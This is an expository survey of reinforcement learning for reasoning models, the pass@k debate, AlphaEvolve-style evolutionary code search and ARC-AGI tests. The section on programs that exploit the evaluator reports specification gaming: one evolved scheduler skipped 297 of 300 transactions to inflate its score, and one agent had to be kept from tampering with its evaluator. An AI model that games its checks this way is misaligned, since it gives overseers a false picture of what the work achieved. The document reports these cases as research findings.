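DeepSeek started with its DeepSeek-V3-Base model, which has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek instructed the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but gave no advice on how to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program compared mathematical answers with an answer key and ran code against tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the correct markers.

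The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each answer with the others to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, rᵢ is its reward, G is the number of answers, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

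Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results give other advantages:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
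| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer. But if all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. (A tiny number added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most on the hardest problems, which are the ones the model most needs to learn. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 answers will all be wrong 85% of the time.

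An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict how well a partly written answer will turn out. The group average makes the second model unnecessary. DeepSeek also limited how far each update could change the probability of an answer. It penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, and replaced that copy every 400 steps.

### What changed during training

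The main test was the AIME, a competition for strong American high school students in which every answer is a whole number. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 questions rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

Some of those questions, or discussions of them, could have been in the pretraining text. But the finished R1 model also solved 75% of the 2025 questions, which came out after its training. Human participants averaged 6.2 out of 15, or 41%.

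R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version stopped partway, wrote that this was an "aha moment", and went back to the original equation. The word "wait" suddenly became much more common at one point in training. DeepSeek had not rewarded checking or length, so these behaviors probably became more common because they led to more correct answers.

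Part of the improvement came from allowing longer answers. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

R1-Zero also developed reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. This did not reduce its reward as long as the answer was right. For R1, DeepSeek added worked examples in a conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language. That reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

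The pretrained model contributed a great deal. Its training text included a large amount of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that this exposure let the model generate plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then reinforce. R1-Zero's behaviour therefore does not show that checking or backtracking originated in reinforcement learning.

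### How much a right-or-wrong mark can teach

The information in a mark depends on how predictable it is. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This gives the two figures from the first section, a maximum of 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.08 bits when p is 1%. At 1%, a right answer carries 6.6 bits because it is so rare, but 99 attempts in 100 are wrong and carry only 0.014 bits each.

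In a 2025 article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord points out that the same problem returns when a model is already very good. Many practical uses require a success rate above 99%, and at that level another success provides almost no information to learn from.

The attempts are also long. Ord estimates that R1's first version used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem and that a version from May 2025 used about 23,000. For programming tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses a million tokens. Attempts of this length reduce the most a model could learn from the same amount of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 compared with pretraining. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning succeeded anyway because it teaches a narrow task in depth, and expects the drawback to be less breadth.

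Also in 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. R1-Zero wrote 10,400 × 32 × 16 answers in training, or about 5.3 million. At 1 bit each, the marks supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, the pretraining text supplied about 44 trillion bits, or 8 million times as much.

If the marks contain so little information, a model should be able to store what it learns from them in relatively few parameters. Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested this with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition:

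$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here W is one of the model's tables of parameters, B and A are much thinner tables, and γ sets the size of the change. In one experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained by trial and error on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each. The marks supplied at most one bit per answer, or 320,000 bits in total. The smallest addition had 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the whole model. When the same company trained models to imitate text, small additions did worse than training the whole model once the dataset was large enough.

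This fits the estimate of how little information the marks contain. A few million bits might still be enough to teach a model which of its existing methods work. The main dispute about R1 and similar models is whether reinforcement learning does more than that.

### Pass@k

A model that gets a question wrong once may still be able to solve it. Researchers therefore use a measure called pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

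$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

For a problem with a 1% success rate, this gives:

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 14.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 256 | 92.4% |
| 1,024 | 99.997% |

Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at a large k shows how many problems a model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but average pass@100 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

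### Evidence that training favours existing solutions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in practice. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models were more accurate with one attempt per question, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with pictures gave similar results.

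In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Using other reinforcement learning methods made little difference.

Guessing is unlikely to explain the base model's mathematics results, although a model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because each program had to pass a set of tests.

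Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that a base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. The probabilities were high, which suggests that the base model could easily have written the solutions itself, though the check used only two problems. They conclude that the training they studied made existing solutions easier to find without adding new kinds of reasoning, but they leave open whether much more training would change this.

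Models did gain new abilities through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts both were given. Each of R1's solutions gives the small model thousands of tokens to learn from, while marking its own attempt right or wrong gives it at most 1 bit.

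Two studies from 2026 examined what reinforcement learning changes in a model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it to train the base version of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, was enough to recover 35% of the gain.

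A few changes can still add a lot of skill. A chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 may play much better, but only because the grandmaster knows which move to suggest. The opening word is stronger evidence, since one fixed word cannot contain a method for solving a particular problem. The mixed system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, which suggests that training had narrowed the range of solutions.

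*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined models with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recognisable patterns, and found that a short period of training mostly strengthened patterns for formatting, such as starting a new step or marking the final answer. When they strengthened those patterns directly in the base model, without training, they recovered around 80% of the gain. They also retested 29 of the school mathematics problems that one model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

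However, Du and colleagues also continued one run for 2,000 more steps. Accuracy, ignoring format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved the answers themselves, not just their presentation.

### ProRL and MATH-Beyond

The best-known opposing result comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project at Nvidia. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and reported that it could solve some problems that its base model failed even after many attempts. They believed earlier training runs had ended too soon for new abilities to develop.

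In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation that accommodates both sides. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training R1-Zero had.) On average, an update changes the model's preference for an option in proportion to how often the model already chooses it. Early in training, a common method that works fairly well therefore gains quickly, while a better method the model rarely tries stays rare. Once the common method approaches its maximum, its growth slows. An occasional success with the rarer method can then stand out and make that method more likely.

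If this account is right, the range of problems a model can solve could first shrink and later grow. Yao and colleagues support the account with mathematics, a toy example and experiments on language models. But the model still has to produce the rare method during training, and the first stage can make that less likely.

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a test for this dispute. From 53,682 candidate problems, they selected 181 high-school competition questions that at least one small model had failed in all 1,024 attempts. Stronger models had solved them, so the questions and answer keys were probably sound. The researchers then gave trained models 1,024 attempts at the problems that their own base models had failed:

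| Trained model | Parameters | Training | Problems the base model failed | Share solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| ProRL, first version | 1.5 billion | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, second version | 1.5 billion | Longer reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
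| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

The ProRL models did solve new problems, but only 9 and 11 of them, and even those figures may be slightly too high. A base model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts has a 60% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, so the base model may already have been able to solve a few of these problems.

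Skywork-OR1 did better, possibly because its training encouraged more varied answers. Distilled models did better still, but their base models and training also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that small models can learn the necessary reasoning but rarely discover it through current reinforcement learning without a teacher.

### Studies that found new abilities

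Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built an artificial task so that they would know what the base model had seen. The task is to reduce a long string of letters to a single letter using rewriting rules, such as one that replaces "dff" with "b". They pretrained a small transformer on single applications of the rules, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching the correct letter in properly written steps. The reward did not depend on whether each step followed the rules.

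The problems had five levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the model could finish within its limit of 256 tokens by applying one rule at a time. At the other four, it needed shortcuts to stay within the limit. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 62.5% of the problems at the easiest level and none of the 16 at either of the two hardest. After reinforcement learning on only the three easiest levels, the model could reliably solve problems at the two hardest within 16 attempts.

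It did this by combining rules. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", a model can replace "bae" with "a" in a single step. Such shortcuts started to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training, so a shorter experiment would have missed them. They overtook single rules after about 12,500 rounds.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a version to imitate its own successful solutions. This version improved faster at first, then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts broke the rules. Imitation copies every step of a solution that reaches the right letter, including any invalid ones. Group-relative training also uses failed attempts, so it discourages an invalid step that appears more often in them than in successful ones.

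A similar effect appeared when Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logical circuits. After training, it produced within 16 attempts valid compressed solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a new procedure out of familiar steps. However, the model could already perform those steps before training, and the easier problems gave it a starting point.

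Cai and colleagues deliberately created such a starting point. They gave five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters 256 attempts at every training problem. For each model, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve and trained it on solutions prepared with a teacher model. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems chosen to match the model's level. They repeated the whole process three times.

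On AIME and a set of 500 MATH problems, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. Because the curriculum included a teacher, this result does not show that trial and error alone produced the new abilities. But the teacher's few dozen worked solutions are far less help than full distillation normally provides.

Agents that use tools may also have more to gain, because one action can reveal what to do next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions by searching for information. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model first has to find out who the director is. When given 64 attempts with up to five searches each, the model could solve 81 out of 100 such chained questions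 after training, up from 77 before. Its score on mathematics, which had not been part of its training, stayed at 84.

After training, the agent could solve five chained questions that it couldn't solve before, but could no longer solve one that it previously could. This is weak evidence that training expanded what it could solve, since six tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. The comparison with another copy of the model, which learned by imitating expert solutions to the same 200 training questions, is more convincing. That copy solved only 73 questions. The agent trained with reinforcement learning could solve nine questions that the copy couldn't, and the copy could solve one that the agent couldn't.

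### Small models and large ones

Nearly all of these results come from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3-Base is more than 20 times as large as the biggest of them. Testing whether training adds ability requires access to the base model and a great many attempts. MATH-Beyond took more than 20,000 processor-hours, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues lacked the resources to test larger models.

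R1 solved 90.0% of the 2024 AIME problems within 64 attempts, compared with 79.8% on a single attempt. To tell how much of this ability training added to the base model, researchers would need the same measurement for DeepSeek-V3-Base.

Larger models may behave differently. Gan and Isola found that random changes to a model's parameters are more likely to help in larger models, so reinforcement learning may also have more improvements to build on in those models. Companies can train for longer and on more varied tasks than was done in these experiments.

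Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning it takes to improve a language model's performance. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* used results from OpenAI's reasoning models and found that matching the gain from 100 times as much computing at the time of answering typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on scaling and that training has probably become much more efficient since those early models. It also argues that more reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of computing at the time of answering, which would count as new ability.

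### Starting from occasional success

The results support premise 4 for a search that starts from scratch, since a model that produced random tokens would almost never answer an AIME question correctly. R1-Zero's base model got 15.6% of its answers right before reinforcement learning. As in the experiments with evolution strategies, most of the search had already happened during pretraining.

The obstacle in premise 4 can become manageable once a model sometimes succeeds. Suppose it solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 answers then has a 1.6% chance of including a correct one. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%, and the model can start to learn from the hard problem.

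Making a model's existing skills more reliable can also let it complete new tasks. A solution with 20 independent steps, each with a 50% chance of being right, succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, the whole solution succeeds 36% of the time. The model could already get each step right some of the time, but in practice it could not complete the whole solution. For long tasks, the distinction between adding ability and making existing solutions more likely therefore matters less than it might seem from the dispute.

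This kind of progress requires a series of problems on which partial skill sometimes earns a reward. People have collected many such problems in mathematics over centuries. For other capacities, the early skills might earn no reward on the available problems, just as the essential bend in Lehman and Stanley's maze earned none. More practice could then make a model better at its current methods and less likely to try the method it needs.

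## Evolving programs with a language model: AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search in which language models rewrite programs and a separate evaluator runs and scores the results. Unlike R1-Zero's training, the search does not change the language models themselves. AutoML-Zero also evolved programs, but it changed them at random.

### How the loop works

AlphaEvolve's forerunner, FunSearch (2023), evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

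The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The user also writes an evaluation function, which gives any version of the program one or more scores. The loop then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database, plus some earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has added, such as equations or a research paper.
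3. A language model replies with edits, each pairing a passage of code with its replacement.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and stores it in the database with its scores.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps a variety, so that the search does not narrow to one idea too early. Most suggestions came from a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with occasional better ones from the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro. Users can save a lot of computing by setting easy tests that a program must pass before a full evaluation, which can take around 100 compute-hours.

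### Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers. The schoolbook way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, by multiplying sums of entries. A 4 by 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 by 2 matrix whose entries are 2 by 2 matrices, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

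Methods of this kind all have the same form:

$$AB = \sum_{s=1}^{r} L_s(A)\,R_s(B)\,P_s$$

Here Lₛ(A) is a weighted sum of the entries of A, and Rₛ(B) is a weighted sum of the entries of B. The method multiplies these two sums, and Pₛ sets how much of the product goes into each entry of the answer. It does this once for each s, so r is the total number of multiplications. The problem is to find weights that make the equation true for every A and B while keeping r as small as possible.

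AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for weights, rather than the weights themselves. The starting program took the standard approach of beginning with random weights and following the gradient to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each candidate program from several random starts and recorded the smallest r the program reached and how often it reached it. The evaluator also rounded the weights to whole or half numbers, so that an almost correct method would not count.

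The language models' edits added random noise to the gradient, made the starting weights smaller, and introduced a penalty for weights far from a whole or half number. After 15 mutations, the search produced a program that found a method with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) doubted that the 48-multiplication method had much practical value, because it uses complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the method could need between 50 and 144 of them for ordinary matrices. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* reports a version that uses only rational numbers, which removes that objection. In August 2026 the same page still listed finding a method with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem.

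### Results on other mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them, improved on it for about 20%, and fell short on the rest. Some improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 non-overlapping spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. Davis complained that the team had published only the problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, and had not said how much human time, computing or failed experimentation the results took.

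Later in 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger trial on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most, improved on several, and did not reach the published results on some others.

The researchers usually wanted a single good construction, but sometimes they asked for a program that would work at every size and scored it on many sizes. For one such problem, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved that it worked, and a third translated the proof into Lean. Scoring programs on many sizes favoured general methods, as scoring them on a hundred tasks did in AutoML-Zero.

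Human help made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results. One problem asked for the smallest set of points in a q by q grid with a certain geometric property. Without hints, AlphaEvolve could find only sets that left out about q log q of the grid's points. When the researchers told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, it did so. It also always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it.

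Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ones. They were judging one system in 2025, and OpenAI's models proved several long-standing conjectures in autumn 2026.

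### What the language model contributes

A random mutation rarely improves a program, because useful changes often involve several lines that must fit together. Suppose an improvement needs five particular instructions, each of which could be any of AutoML-Zero's 65 operations. Random choice would get all five right about once in 1.2 billion tries, even if it always put them in the right place. If the first four instructions do nothing without the fifth, selection cannot favor programs that have only some of the five.

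A language model can write all five at once because it was trained on similar code. Adding noise to a gradient and penalising unwanted values are both familiar techniques in machine learning, so the model only had to suggest them where they might help. The evaluator then determined whether they did.

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when they used only a small model, left out the background information, or had the model edit the starting program every time instead of building on earlier successes. The last two changes also worsened results on the sphere problem. They averaged only three runs for each comparison.

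A stronger model is not always worth the extra money. On one easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but could still beat the published record for a few dollars. On the harder grid problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. Some runs did better with a mixture of models than with the strongest alone, possibly because the weaker model's suggestions added variety.

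### Evolution against simpler searches

These results don't show how much the evolutionary part contributes. Having a language model write many programs from scratch and keeping the best might work almost as well. In 2026, several groups tested this with open systems that resemble AlphaEvolve, such as OpenEvolve.

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 fixed strategies for choosing which program to edit next. The comparison covered all 12 combinations of four language models and three mathematical problems, and generated more than 3.1 million programs. The baseline always edited the best program found so far.

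No strategy was reliably better than the baseline. The most promising one edited a random earlier program 20% of the time. A strategy with no real advantage would do that well in only 2.3% of cases, but among 30 such independent strategies, at least one would do so about half the time. The full OpenEvolve strategy ranked last. Starting 12 runs with various strategies and repeatedly dropping the weakest did help, raising the average score from 84.35% to 85.75% for the same number of generated programs.

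Comparisons based on too few runs can also rank the wrong system first. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. On one task, planning cheap data transfers, a system called EvoX ranked last when the researchers counted one run per system and first when they counted the best of 40. Published comparisons usually rely on one to three runs.

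Neither study compared evolution with writing programs from scratch at equal cost. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, did so. An evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, so each new program cost about six times as many tokens as one written from scratch. Earlier comparisons had allowed both methods the same number of programs, which gave evolution about six times the budget. The table shows evolution's best score divided by the best score from scratch, as a range across the three systems:

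| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading points out in a triangle (the Heilbronn problem) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Planning data transfers | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles into a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling work for language models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal tokens, evolution's lead over sampling from scratch was 5% or less on every task except the Heilbronn problem. But evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had mostly levelled off, so a larger budget might have widened the gap. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) also found that simple methods could compete with elaborate ones in several fields.

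This is consistent with the tests by Novikov and colleagues, because evolution should matter most when a good program can keep improving through many small edits. Oved and colleagues think this is why evolution helped on the Heilbronn problem. Matrix multiplication, with its 15 mutations, may be similar. On the other tasks, most of the useful knowledge seems to have been in the model already.

A language model can also choose the search strategy. In *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent chooses which earlier programs to look at, runs its own experiments and changes its approach when it gets stuck. On 11 mathematical and computing tasks, it matched or beat every earlier system that used the same model.

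### Programs that exploit the evaluator

According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator. It therefore can't handle tasks that require people to carry out experiments by hand. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* describes a commercial version that includes the language models, the database and the prompts, but the customer has to supply the evaluator.

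A gap in the evaluator's checks can ruin the search. In the transaction-scheduling task, programs had to arrange three batches of 100 database transactions so that they finished quickly. The evaluator checked schedules for repeated transactions but not for missing ones. One program scheduled a single transaction from each batch, skipped the other 297, and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. Oved and colleagues found that in the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick. Once they required complete schedules, the apparent fivefold advantage of the system behind that run over sampling from scratch fell to 2%.

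Georgiev and colleagues saw similar behaviour in AlphaEvolve. For example, when a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked only certain points, the search could exploit the gaps between those points. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found weaknesses in several evaluators from earlier work. They kept their own evaluator outside the agent's workspace so that the agent could not tamper with it.

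### Evaluators that change during the search

Many tasks have no evaluator. To check whether an agent has reorganised a folder as instructed, someone has to write a program for that particular instruction. For the MCPMark benchmark, experts took several hours to create each task and its checker.

In *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the evaluators. For each instruction, the model generated correct outcomes, wrong outcomes and near misses, then wrote a program to tell them apart. This evaluator stayed fixed while a search improved the agent's prompts and methods. If the evaluator then accepted a wrong outcome from a weak agent, the system compared that outcome with a strong agent's and used the differences to create new test cases. The revised evaluator had to pass both the old and new cases.

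On 30 file-management tasks, the search raised the weak agent's successes from 6 to 18 and the strong agent's from 27 to 30, as measured by MCPMark's checkers. The model-written evaluators wrongly accepted three of the weak agent's results, and revising the evaluators fixed all three errors. The search never used MCPMark's checkers, but the researchers needed them to find which accepted results were wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that without such a checker, their system would need another way to decide when to revise an evaluator.

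Another approach adds checks for parts of a problem. In Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, a language model divides a problem into sub-goals during the search and gives each one its own check. A candidate's score is

$$s = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{s}$$

where V is the score for the whole problem, s̄ is the average score for its sub-goals, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose the problem is to compute (4 + 6) × 3 / 2 − 5, with one sub-goal for the fraction and another for the subtraction. If α is 0.5, a candidate that gets only the fraction right scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 instead of 0. The model thus does the dividing that premise 2 requires. Training on solutions from this search improved models on hard reasoning tasks where standard reinforcement learning had barely helped.

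Li and colleagues describe two other systems with changing evaluators or tests. The table shows what each approach still holds fixed:

| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| VeriEvolve | Evaluators written by a model | MCPMark's checkers |
| Bidirectional Evolutionary Search | Sub-goals and their checks | The original checker, if there is one |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Learned evaluators | Examples with known correct results |
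| Self-modifying Lean agents | The benchmark problems | The proof checker Lean |

Bidirectional Evolutionary Search comes closest to working without a fixed check. On competition mathematics and programming problems, the model writes the check for the whole problem as well as for its parts. This beat taking a majority vote among answers with the same amount of computing, but the researchers still needed answer keys and tests to confirm that it had worked.

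### Agents that rewrite themselves

A coding agent is a program, so a loop can evolve the agent too. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, the Huxley Gödel Machine, agents modify their own code, and a coding benchmark supplies the score. A related system, HyperAgents, evolves both the part that solves tasks and the part that makes the changes.

Improvement might speed up, since an agent that programs better may also be better at rewriting agents. But a coding benchmark measures that ability only indirectly. An agent could score higher by getting better at the benchmark's kind of task without getting better at redesigning itself or at anything outside programming, so a higher score alone can't establish transfer.

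AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of the Gemini models it uses. It made one heavily used calculation 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues called such gains moderate and said that each round of improvement took months.

### Fewer trials and better scores

The scheduling program that skipped 297 transactions fits premise 1 exactly. The score rewarded speed but not completeness, so the search produced a fast program that left transactions out. Systems that revise their evaluators can close such gaps only if something else reveals them. Human-written checkers did this for file management, but nobody has an equivalent for reasoning in general.

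The evidence supports Premise 4 less well, at least for problems like these. An AutoML-Zero run could test about 10¹³ programs, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands. The comparison is rough, because the two systems worked on different problems and a single AlphaEvolve program may try millions of constructions when it runs. Still, the number of trials needed depends on how much knowledge the proposer starts with as well as on the size of the search space. AlphaEvolve's language models got that knowledge from pretraining, much as R1-Zero did.

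The choice of score also affects how well the search works. In one geometry problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders instead of counting the touching pairs, and the search was faster and more successful. The count would not have changed as two cylinders moved closer together until they touched. They could use distances because they knew that a smaller gap was progress. Lehman and Stanley expect that kind of knowledge to be missing for more ambitious goals.

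## ARC-AGI: testing how systems handle unfamiliar tasks

In the newest of François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, a system has to work out what counts as success as part of the task. AlphaEvolve never has to do this, because its users write an evaluator for each problem before the search begins. The ARC-AGI series began with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles Chollet published in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series.

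### Why Chollet tests learning instead of skill

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, because developers can make a system skilled at any fixed task by building in knowledge or giving it enough practice. AlphaZero's chess results, for example, are weak evidence of how quickly it would learn a game it had never seen.

If two systems reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million, they would score the same on a test of skill. Chollet would rate the first as far more intelligent, unless its developers had already built in most of what it needed to know. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, the exact version of his measure depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it for a real system.

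The ARC-AGI tests try to measure how systems handle unfamiliar tasks by limiting how much prior knowledge and practice can help. Every puzzle has a different rule and comes with only a few examples. The puzzles also avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and can block one another, or that a closed shape has an inside.

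### A puzzle and a game

Each puzzle in the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, shows example pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that a puzzle usually has two to six example pairs, and that the rule might be to complete a pattern or to remove everything except the largest shape.

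In a made-up puzzle of this kind, the first example shows a red square moving down three rows to the bottom of the grid. The rule could be "move down three rows" or "fall to the bottom". In the second example, a blue square starts one row above the bottom and moves down one row, so only "fall to the bottom" fits. The test grid has a green square high above a yellow one on the bottom row. The green square should land on top of the yellow one. Neither example shows one square landing on another, but a person who knows that solid things don't pass through each other will probably get it right.

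ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

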